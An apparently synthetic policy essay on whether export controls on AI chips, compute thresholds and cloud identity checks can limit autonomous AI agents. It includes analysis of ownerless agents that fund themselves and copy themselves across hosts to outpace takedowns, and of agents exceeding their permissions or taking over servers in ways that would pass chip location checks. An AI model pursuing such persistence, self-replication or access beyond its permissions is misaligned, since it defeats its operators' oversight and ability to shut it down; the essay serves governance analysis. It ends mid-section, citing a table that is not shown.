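# Whether access controls on compute and software can limit autonomous AI agents

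## What an autonomous agent needs, and where access can be restricted

Access controls on AI are the rules and technical measures that determine who may obtain specialised chips, rented computing time, finished models and the software around them. Governments impose some of these controls by law, as the United States does when it requires licences to export advanced AI chips. Companies impose others by choice, for instance by offering a strong model only to selected customers. The people who wrote these rules mostly had human buyers in mind, such as a rival state, a careless firm or a criminal. Autonomous agents are AI models joined to tools and memory so that they can pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. How far controls on buyers can also limit these agents depends on what an agent needs to run and who can withhold it.

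Compute is computing power, meaning chips and the time they run. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model. An agent needs only inference to act. The finished model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run it. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for it.

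### The parts of an agent

Researchers have never agreed on a sharp line between agents and other software. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) treated agency as a matter of degree. They considered a system more agentic the less its operator has to specify how to do a task, the more directly its actions affect the world without a human in between, the more it behaves as if built for a definite objective, and the more its decisions depend on one another over a long period. They added that a system's agency does not shift responsibility from people to the program.

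For access control, the parts an agent needs matter more than how an agent is defined. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. They call the software that drives the loop the harness, and the software that supplies tools and memory the scaffold. Together these make up the agent software. The agent also needs chips to run the model, accounts with the services it uses, and money to pay for them.

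A developer can easily withhold a model's weights as long as it has never released them. If it keeps them on its own servers and sells only the model's outputs, every turn of the agent's loop passes through those servers, and the developer can close the customer's account at any time. Much of the market worked this way at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which belong to three American companies. However, developers cannot recall open-weight models after release (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

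Access to agent software is much harder to restrict. The software is ordinary code that can be copied in seconds, and the developers of seven of the 30 indexed agents had already published theirs. Good agent software can turn a modest model into a capable agent, so a control that covers only the model leaves out part of what makes the agent effective.

Whether an agent's operator needs AI chips depends on where the model runs. If the agent calls a company's model over the internet, the model runs in the company's data centre and the program that controls the agent can run on a laptop, so a ban on selling AI chips to the operator would not stop the agent. An operator who runs a private copy of the model's weights needs AI chips, and has to buy them, rent them or steal access to them.

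An agent's accounts and money are often the quickest things to cut off. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a human sponsor supplies the accounts, compute and means of payment, and revoking the credentials is enough to halt the agent. Cryptocurrency weakens this control somewhat. A program can control a crypto wallet because doing so requires only a secret key, and no bank checks who holds it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cautions that although a wallet lets an agent pay without a human approving each transaction, the people who run the model or the servers can still switch them off.

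### Whom a control would have to stop

To a seller or regulator, an agent that does what its operator wants is a tool, however long it works unattended, and the operator is the party to stop. Controls on buyers work best here, since the operator has to get chips, model access or an account from someone who can refuse. Refusal is more effective against a private person, who depends on sellers for all of these, than against a state that has its own data centres and its own copy of a good model and so depends on hardly anyone. Outsiders may also struggle to tell that an agent is at work, let alone whose it is. For 21 of the 30 agents they studied, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing to users or websites that they were dealing with an AI, and six agents presented themselves to websites as a normal Chrome browser.

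An agent can sometimes do more than its operator permits. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, distinguish an agent's affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities its environment offers for affecting the world, from its permissions, meaning its authorisation to use them. For example, an agent might have a command line and an internet connection, but instructions that cover only the files in one folder. Its affordances then far exceed its permissions, and only the model's behaviour and any barriers the operator has set up keep it inside the folder.

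In such a case, the operator may be a legitimate customer who bought its chips or model access lawfully and would have passed any identity check. The program itself has to be stopped mid-run, and only the operator, the company serving the model, or the owner of the system the agent has entered can do that. Stix and colleagues therefore emphasize that the operator should grant the agent only the minimum access its task requires from the start. A working stop button also helps. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, four that ran autonomously had none, and two browser agents gave the user no easy way to intervene until the task was over.

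Qu and colleagues describe what an agent would need to run without an operator. It would have to work without human oversight, earn and spend enough to keep itself running, move or copy itself between machines so that no single actor could easily shut it down, and adapt as conditions changed. They express two of these requirements as inequalities. An agent can support itself financially when its expected revenue at least equals its costs, including inference, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It persists when it brings new copies online faster than others take copies down.

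Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that no agent met the full description, partly for economic reasons. They cited a 2025 benchmark of freelance work on which even leading agents completed only 2.5% of projects. That figure comes from an older generation of models and is a poor guide to what agents can earn now. Partial versions already exist. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, an exercise in speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) describe Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets, issue crypto tokens to pay their running costs and create successor agents. They argue that every existing oversight tool depends on the human who today funds the wallet, provides the compute and answers for the results. If the owner of an agent on a blockchain dies or loses the keys, the agent keeps running until its wallet is empty, and it restarts if anyone adds funds.

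An ownerless agent has no customer whom a provider could refuse, so controls have to target the companies that host the agent, serve its model or process its payments. Qu and colleagues argue that pressure on these companies can make ownerless agents rarer but can't rule them out, since an agent can spread across providers and countries. The crypto survey's caution about wallets weighs against this. Which view fits depends mostly on whether the agent has its own copy of the model's weights. If it calls a closed model, the company serving that model can shut it down, however much money the agent has. No model provider can do this to an agent running its own copy of an open-weight model, but the agent still has to find a suitable machine and a host willing to take its money each time it copies itself. A control that slows copying or speeds up takedowns could therefore reverse the second inequality,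 even if some hosts never cooperated.

The wider literature discusses much of this as "loss of control", which the *International AI Safety Report* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". This is stricter than the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Stix and colleagues note does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. An agent that overstepped its permissions and that its operator shut down the next day would fall outside the report's definition, even if it had done a good deal of damage.

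### The case for controlling chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) shaped much of the current argument that governments should regulate AI through its hardware. The paper starts from the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so anyone can copy them easily once they are public. Compute requires chips, which are physical objects, and a chip that is busy with one user's computation is not available for another's.

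Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute convenient to regulate. Large installations are detectable because they draw a great deal of power and need industrial-scale cooling. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever possesses one can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed and memory. Finally, very few firms make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of processor most AI runs on. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, but rate a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability.

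Excludability matters for agents that take compute without permission as well as for buyers. Sastry and colleagues argue that owners can easily expel an intruder from their chips once they detect the intrusion, for example from unexplained energy use. But detecting it can be difficult. A small job on a busy cluster barely affects the electricity bill, and satellite images can reveal a data centre but not which models are running inside it.

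Sastry and colleagues also limited their case for regulating compute to the development of frontier models, the most capable of their day. They did not think it feasible or desirable to regulate every instance of a model in use, and they advised governments to leave small-scale compute alone. One of their reasons for regulating development was that deployment is hard to see, since a single copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware and could be almost anywhere. That reasoning supports controls on who can build a new model, but it is much less useful for limiting an agent built on a model that already exists.

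### Training against inference

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of only a few GPUs can run it. Training involves processing an enormous amount of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, which in practice takes thousands of chips with fast connections between them, usually in one place. A regulator can therefore look for the building and question a small number of companies. Running the model requires only enough memory to hold the weights and chips fast enough to give answers at a useful speed.

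Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). NVIDIA lists 141 GB of memory for its H200, a data-centre chip sold in servers of four or eight. Eight of them hold 1,128 GB, consistent with the 1.1 TB NVIDIA advertises for the eight-chip server. The weights therefore fit on one machine, with roughly 128 GB left over for the text the model is working on. People also run such models this way. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*, for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives a cluster of eight GPUs as the smallest unit on the H200 platform.

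Models have grown since. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about 1.56 TB, according to Nvidia's main rival, AMD, and would need at least twelve H200s to hold it in memory. The deployment recipe in NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* documentation specifies 32 of them. AMD fitted the model onto eight of its newer MI355X chips, which have more memory each. Chip memory and model size are both rising, and one copy still needs between one server and a few. A cluster of 10,000 training chips is about 300 times the size of a 32-chip installation, and a cluster of 100,000 is 12,500 times the size of an eight-chip server.

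A server like this can support only a limited number of agents at a time, however, and an operator who wants to run a hundred thousand in parallel still needs a data centre. Scarce chips can therefore limit how many agents run and how fast, even where they cannot prevent a determined group from running a few. This limit is more useful against harms that require volume, such as mass fraud, than against a break-in at one poorly defended network, which a few agents may be able to carry out.

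This difference in scale also makes timing important. Restricting training can prevent a dangerous model from being created. Barnett argues that once such a model exists, containing it requires monitoring even small clusters, and that nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of its weights is gone.

### Compute thresholds in law

Governments have based rules on training compute, which is the easiest of an agent's needs to measure. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on additional obligations. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting requirement at 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher, but President Trump revoked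 the order in January 2025.

Both figures count training only. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed these regimes and the United Kingdom's non-statutory equivalent and found that none of them addresses inference. According to NVIDIA's figures, an eight-chip H200 server has a theoretical peak of a little over 32 million billion operations a second. At that rate, it would take about ten years to perform 10^25 operations. Agents could work on the server from the first minute, and none of those operations would count towards the European threshold, because they would all be inference.

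Inference also makes the threshold a weaker measure of what a model can do. A developer can train a smaller model and let it compute for longer on each problem, by sampling many answers or reasoning at greater length. Ansari gives the illustration of a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 this way, which is below both thresholds. He still regards thresholds as a useful first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, which seems fair, but the filter applies to the developer during training and doesn't restrict anyone who later downloads the model.

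The law could instead regulate inference. Ansari examined twenty possible mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and judged that fifteen already use technology in commercial production. The mechanisms work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user has modest skills. Ansari found none adequate against a capable state running a model itself. Anyone who can retrain a model's weights can also remove the safeguards built into them, though limits imposed by an outside platform may survive.

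The same access control can be strong against one party and useless against another, and it can come too early or too late to stop a particular agent. A chip export licence applies when hardware crosses a border, an identity check when a customer opens an account, a training cap before the model exists, and a password revocation while the agent is running. Export rules, cloud checks, limits on particular models, and the older controls on guns, ciphers and uranium can all be assessed by whom they stop (a state, a firm, a person or the program itself) and when.

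## United States export controls on AI chips

The United States restricts AI chips mainly by controlling their export. A seller needs a licence to send an advanced chip to certain countries or buyers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses it. A buyer in Ohio who wants the same chip for a data centre there needs no licence. The rules are aimed mainly at China. BIS treats the chips as dual-use technology, which has both ordinary and dangerous uses.

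### How the controls work

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is and who will receive it. BIS measures power mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can carry out per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Since late 2023, BIS has controlled data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some slower ones that have high performance for their area. Nvidia's H200 can carry out about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, excluding a shortcut for data with many zeros, so its TPP is about 15,800.

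The controls apply to other countries as well as China. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* that the H200 needs a licence for countries in three of BIS's groups, with exceptions for some friendly states. One of these groups, D:5, consists of countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A licence is also necessary, wherever the chips are going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

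BIS reviews some applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it will normally refuse them, and others case by case. The rules also bind foreign companies that resell American chips. However, Nvidia sells many chips through distributors, who sell to many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia or a server builder is liable for a reseller's actions only if it knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips. Warning signs in a transaction require the seller to ask questions, and the seller may not deliberately avoid learning the answers.

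### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department introduced the first general controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022. It tightened them in October 2023 and added the rule on headquarters and parent companies, which took effect that November. Nvidia designed new chips to stay within the limits. One of these, the H20, was much slower at arithmetic than Nvidia's best chips but kept fast memory, which made it better suited to inference than to training. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when the department began requiring a licence for them.

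In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a far broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It set up licensing tiers for destinations worldwide and controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements, though it did not formally repeal them.

Policy towards China loosened further in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips that American exporters ship to China or Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read and write memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

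The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders. It must also show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Before a batch leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from it. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and know-your-customer checks, and list any remote users in China and seven other places. A buyer that rents out computing time must keep military users and other prohibited parties from reaching the chips over the internet.

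Under the new policy, chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, before they can go to China. ArentFox Schiff suggests that the tariff may be how the government collects the 25% share of revenue that President Trump announced in December 2025, since the law forbids charging a fee for an export licence. The easier review covers only buyers located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned firms elsewhere, so a company in Shanghai may have a better chance of getting H200s than its own subsidiary in Malaysia.

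The 2023 requirement for firms with Chinese parents had confused exporters. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS stated that the requirement had remained in force throughout. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* that companies might have broken it by reading the May 2025 announcement too broadly. Until further notice, BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had. A separate rule in November 2026 extended licensing to some chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

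Congress may soon tighten the controls again. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three export-control measures and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. The package also includes the Match Act, and it targets chipmaking equipment from firms such as ASML as well as chips. Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the previous year's bill.

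### How many chips have leaked

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand (CNAS 2023). CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

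That estimate comes from a simulation of two routes, one in which shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and another in which real cloud companies serve as fronts for large orders. The researchers repeatedly drew values for uncertain quantities, such as the number of fronts and the size of orders, to produce a range of totals. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's previous leading chip, though CNAS described these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

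*Diversion and resale* (2026), a later study by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers smuggling through the end of 2025. It gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the compute of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. In physical chips, the median is about 466,000. Epoch combined an estimate based on reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which had a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with one based on the number of sellers in China and the volumes they handled, which had a median of about 700,000.

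The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch based much of its resale model on CNAS's, and a 2025 estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure. Epoch's other calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, a range based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The implied total is eight times as large at the low end of that range as at the high end.

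According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's customs records list $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's list only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't establish what the shipments contained. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips directly from the chip manufacturer TSMC.

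The prosecutions vary widely in size. Epoch's list of cases includes a college student who brought in six chips and a company called Hao Global that handled 1,776, which are believed to have reached China, according to a plea deal. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse people connected with the American server builder Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, which Epoch converts to around 80,000 chips. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 and suggests that the true amount was larger.

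In December 2026 prosecutors added a defendant to that case, a Chinese electronics executive who they say worked on behalf of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). He allegedly used his own companies to hide who was ordering the servers. Some of the alleged customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

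Epoch's list of alleged diversions includes Megaspeed because the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them. Together, the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up about nine-tenths of the compute on the list. Epoch counted the two cases separately in April, but the new indictment links them, so the list may count some servers twice.

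### Checking where the chips are

CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS's annual budget for export enforcement was $55 million. Avellar and Grunewald therefore looked for checks that would not need many more government inspectors. They examined ten methods that they think the United States could introduce within about a year, and suggested that BIS accredit private auditors to carry out many of them. No such accreditation system exists yet.

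One proposal is to check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the message, and the chip answers using a secret built-in key, which proves its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in China could not pass this test with a server in Singapore. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. The firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop, and the server network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

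A smuggler could still interfere with the measurement. Sending the reply by an indirect route delays it and leaves the chip's location uncertain. A fast private line can make a distant chip seem closer if the checker has allowed for ordinary internet delays. A stricter time limit would prevent this, but it would also fail some honest owners with slow connections. An attacker who took over one of the trusted servers could fake the timings.

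The check also works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it would miss chips diverted during shipping or storage. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* addresses this gap by proposing that only approved carriers move the chips and that they use digital shipping documents that are harder to forge.

The Super Micro case illustrates a weakness of physical inspections. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers filled a facility with dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, after the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald still rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but they advise inspectors to confirm the identity of everyone present and test whether the equipment works. Video inspections are cheaper,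 but someone could replace the camera feed with an AI-generated one. Inspectors can make this harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack.

BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. This would be good at finding large diversions. If a company had secretly diverted 10% of its chips, 30 random requests would have about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If it had diverted only eight chips out of 10,000, the chance would be about 2%. Eight H200s are enough to run a model of about 1 terabyte, so the method would probably miss a diversion large enough to supply a small group of agents.

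The remaining proposals concern customers and how they use the chips. Sellers would examine company ownership more closely in high-risk sales, and auditors would confirm that they had. These checks can expose a shell company before a sale but cannot show what happens to the chips afterwards. Auditors could also compare a customer's declared purpose with its normal business, though a well-funded buyer could set up a front company whose business would explain a large order.

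Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computation each customer of a cloud company has received. The provider would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed used and the time they ran. A customer could evade the audit by dividing its work among several providers, unless the providers shared information. To reduce the burden, Avellar and Grunewald would exempt customers below some threshold, which would leave out most people running a few agents. They acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of compute.

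### How little an agent needs

Export controls target states and firms that want thousands of chips, and they apply when hardware is sold or shipped. The table shows how many copies of Kimi K3 could run on each of Epoch's chip quantities, assuming 32 H200s per copy, as in NVIDIA's recipe. Thirty-two H100s, which have less memory, could also hold the model's weights. For comparison, the last column shows how many 10,000-chip clusters each quantity could form, using the smaller of Barnett's two cluster sizes for training a frontier model.

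| Quantity | Chips | Copies of the model, at 32 chips each | Number of 10,000-chip training clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global (plea deal) | 1,776 | 55 | 0.2 |
| Megaspeed (chips unaccounted for; company denies wrongdoing) | about 50,000 | about 1,560 | 5 |
| Super Micro (alleged) | about 80,000 | about 2,500 | 8 |
| Epoch AI's median estimate through 2025 | about 466,000 | about 14,600 | 47 |

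The Hao Global chips would have been far too few to train a frontier model, but they could have run 55 copies of one. A hundred copies would take 3,200 chips, which is 4% of the alleged Super Micro quantity and 0.7% of Epoch's median estimate of all smuggled chips. Enforcement could therefore stop 99% of that total and still leave enough chips for more than a hundred copies. With a model that fits on eight H200s, a hundred copies would take 800 chips, or 1% of the Super Micro quantity, and each copy can serve several agents at once.

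Many operators would not need to smuggle chips, because they use a company's hosted model or live in the United States or most allied countries, where a person can buy a server without an export licence. The controls do even less against an agent that exceeds its permissions. If an agent takes over servers in a licensed data centre, the chips remain at the approved site and still belong to the approved buyer, so they would pass every location check.

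Supporters of the controls can still argue that a shortage of chips limits how many copies of a model can run and slows the training of the next one. At 32 chips each, 100,000 copies would need 3.2 million chips, nearly seven times Epoch's median estimate of all chips smuggled through 2025.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers are short of compute. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided a third of China's AI compute but only about 3% of the world's, which implies that China had less than a tenth of global AI compute at the end of 2025. Chips on the Chinese grey market can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would have little reason to pay if they could easily get chips another way. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China were trained on Chinese chips, so developers there still depend on foreign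 hardware, though they have managed to get it.

Domestic production has not ended China's chip shortage. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which make large-scale production more expensive for China, and unreliable software for Chinese chips. Supply elsewhere is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the American chip company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, roughly three times Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025.

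The severity of the shortage has varied, however. CNAS cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. The lower prices suggest there was no severe general shortage at the time, although rental prices for existing chips are weak evidence of whether a company could assemble a large new training cluster.

Legal sales under American policy could also relieve the shortage more than smuggling has. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* puts the January 2026 volume cap at about 900,000 H200-equivalents, compared with an estimated 390,000 from Huawei's production in 2026. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so legal sales up to the cap would exceed Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. China's government may not let its companies buy that many. In the United States,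 the AI Overwatch Act as reported targets Blackwell-class chips, a newer generation than the H200.

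## Identity checks and licences for cloud computing

A company that cannot buy AI chips can often rent them. Cloud providers sell time on chips in their data centres over the internet, so a firm in Beijing can run a model on chips in Jakarta without importing them. Renting also suits a small operator who needs eight chips for a month and has nowhere to put a server. A chip exporter can only refuse a sale, but a cloud provider keeps the hardware, so it can also switch the machines off after accepting a customer.

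In a know-your-customer check, a seller establishes who a customer is before providing a service. Banks must run these checks to keep criminals from moving money under false names. In 2023, Egan and Heim argued that the United States should place a similar duty on companies that supply compute for advanced AI development. Heim and colleagues expanded the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which, in Ansari's summary, gave cloud providers four roles. As securers, they would protect the models and equipment in their data centres. As record-keepers, they would document who used how much compute, and as verifiers, they would check what customers told them. As enforcers, they would cut off customers who broke the rules, which is the most important role when an agent has exceeded its permissions.

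These proposals first dealt with training large models. A company that does this is easy to identify and commits to a long job. Ansari points out that providers receive inference work as a very large number of small requests, many generated by programs, and nobody has yet worked out how to apply the same checks to inference.

### How renting came under export law

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and have their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity check would have applied to small accounts as well as large ones, which makes this proposal more relevant to agents than most of what followed. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank,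 objected in 2024 that customer checks by cloud providers were incompatible with other rules, including those on privacy (cited in Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI). In December 2026, Microsoft was still asking the government to make customer screening compulsory.

Export law had a gap for cloud computing. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So even after shipping an advanced chip to China came to require a licence, a data centre in another country could still let a Chinese company use the same chip remotely. Among the exceptions, Avellar and Grunewald mention that Americans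 who helped to train AI models might need a licence if they knew the work would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for organisations from embargoed countries.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access to advanced chips where national security or foreign policy is at risk. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the bill was still before Congress in July 2026. In November, BIS acted without the bill by attaching new conditions to the chips, over which it already had authority, rather than declaring cloud access to be an export.

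### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. (An executive order has told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.)

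Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, the performance measure in the chip export rules, or about 760 H200s.

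The count covers a single data centre or a group of linked ones that share resources and balance their workloads as a unit. A data centre can also come to need a licence long after the chips were sold. If one in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese tenant, it needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

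BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it does not think they pose the same threat. That exemption depends on what the chips are used for, which a regulator will find harder to check than who is renting them.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS warned that it might impose import restrictions or tighter export rules on countries that tolerate evasion. The same document formally repealed most of the Biden administration's diffusion framework, including its export classification for model weights.

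Unlike the compute thresholds in European law and in Biden's executive order, this rule applies to inference, because it limits how much chip capacity a company can have access to, whatever the company uses it for. BIS wrote that it intended the rule to cover both training and running advanced models. But the limit is high for anyone who only wants to run agents. At 32 chips per copy, 760 H200s could run 23 copies of Kimi K3, and at eight chips per copy they could run 95 copies of a model of about 1 terabyte. A Chinese company could rent that many chips from one data centre without triggering the rule, and an American or French company could rent any number, provided it had no parent company in China or another listed country.

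### Responses from providers and Chinese developers

Bitdeer AI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, responded by blocking connections from embargoed countries to its GPU and token services and strengthening its identity reviews for all customers, as EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026) reported. The block relies on IP addresses, which indicate where a connection seems to come from, but the rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would keep access unless the identity review discovered who owned it, while a French tourist in Shanghai would lose access. An agent usually connects from the IP address of the server it runs on, which may be far from its operator.

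Bitdeer reviews the identity of every customer, not only those who might use the hundreds of chips needed to reach the rule's threshold. This is some evidence that universal checks are commercially possible, at least for a provider that risks losing its chip supply if it makes a mistake.

The rule quickly affected at least one Chinese developer, Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3. Two weeks before the rule, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that the company was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe to use remotely through neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters. After BIS announced the rule, Moonshot dropped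 a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) suggested that the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to twelve or more. Z.AI, a rival Chinese developer, had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until 2027. These are early forecasts, and either company could still obtain a licence or find other chips. If the forecasts are right, people who run agents on Chinese open-weight models will wait longer for better models, though they can keep using the ones they have already downloaded.

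### How much computing one agent uses

The customer audit that Avellar and Grunewald propose, which multiplies peak speed, utilisation, time and number of chips, would barely register a single agent. Suppose an operator rents eight chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about what an H200 can do with 16-bit numbers. If the chips run at 40% of their peak for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the total is:

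10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 × 8 ≈ 8 × 10^21 FLOP

At this rate the operator would need about 1,000 years to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in Biden's executive order. The table gives the same calculation for larger numbers of chips.

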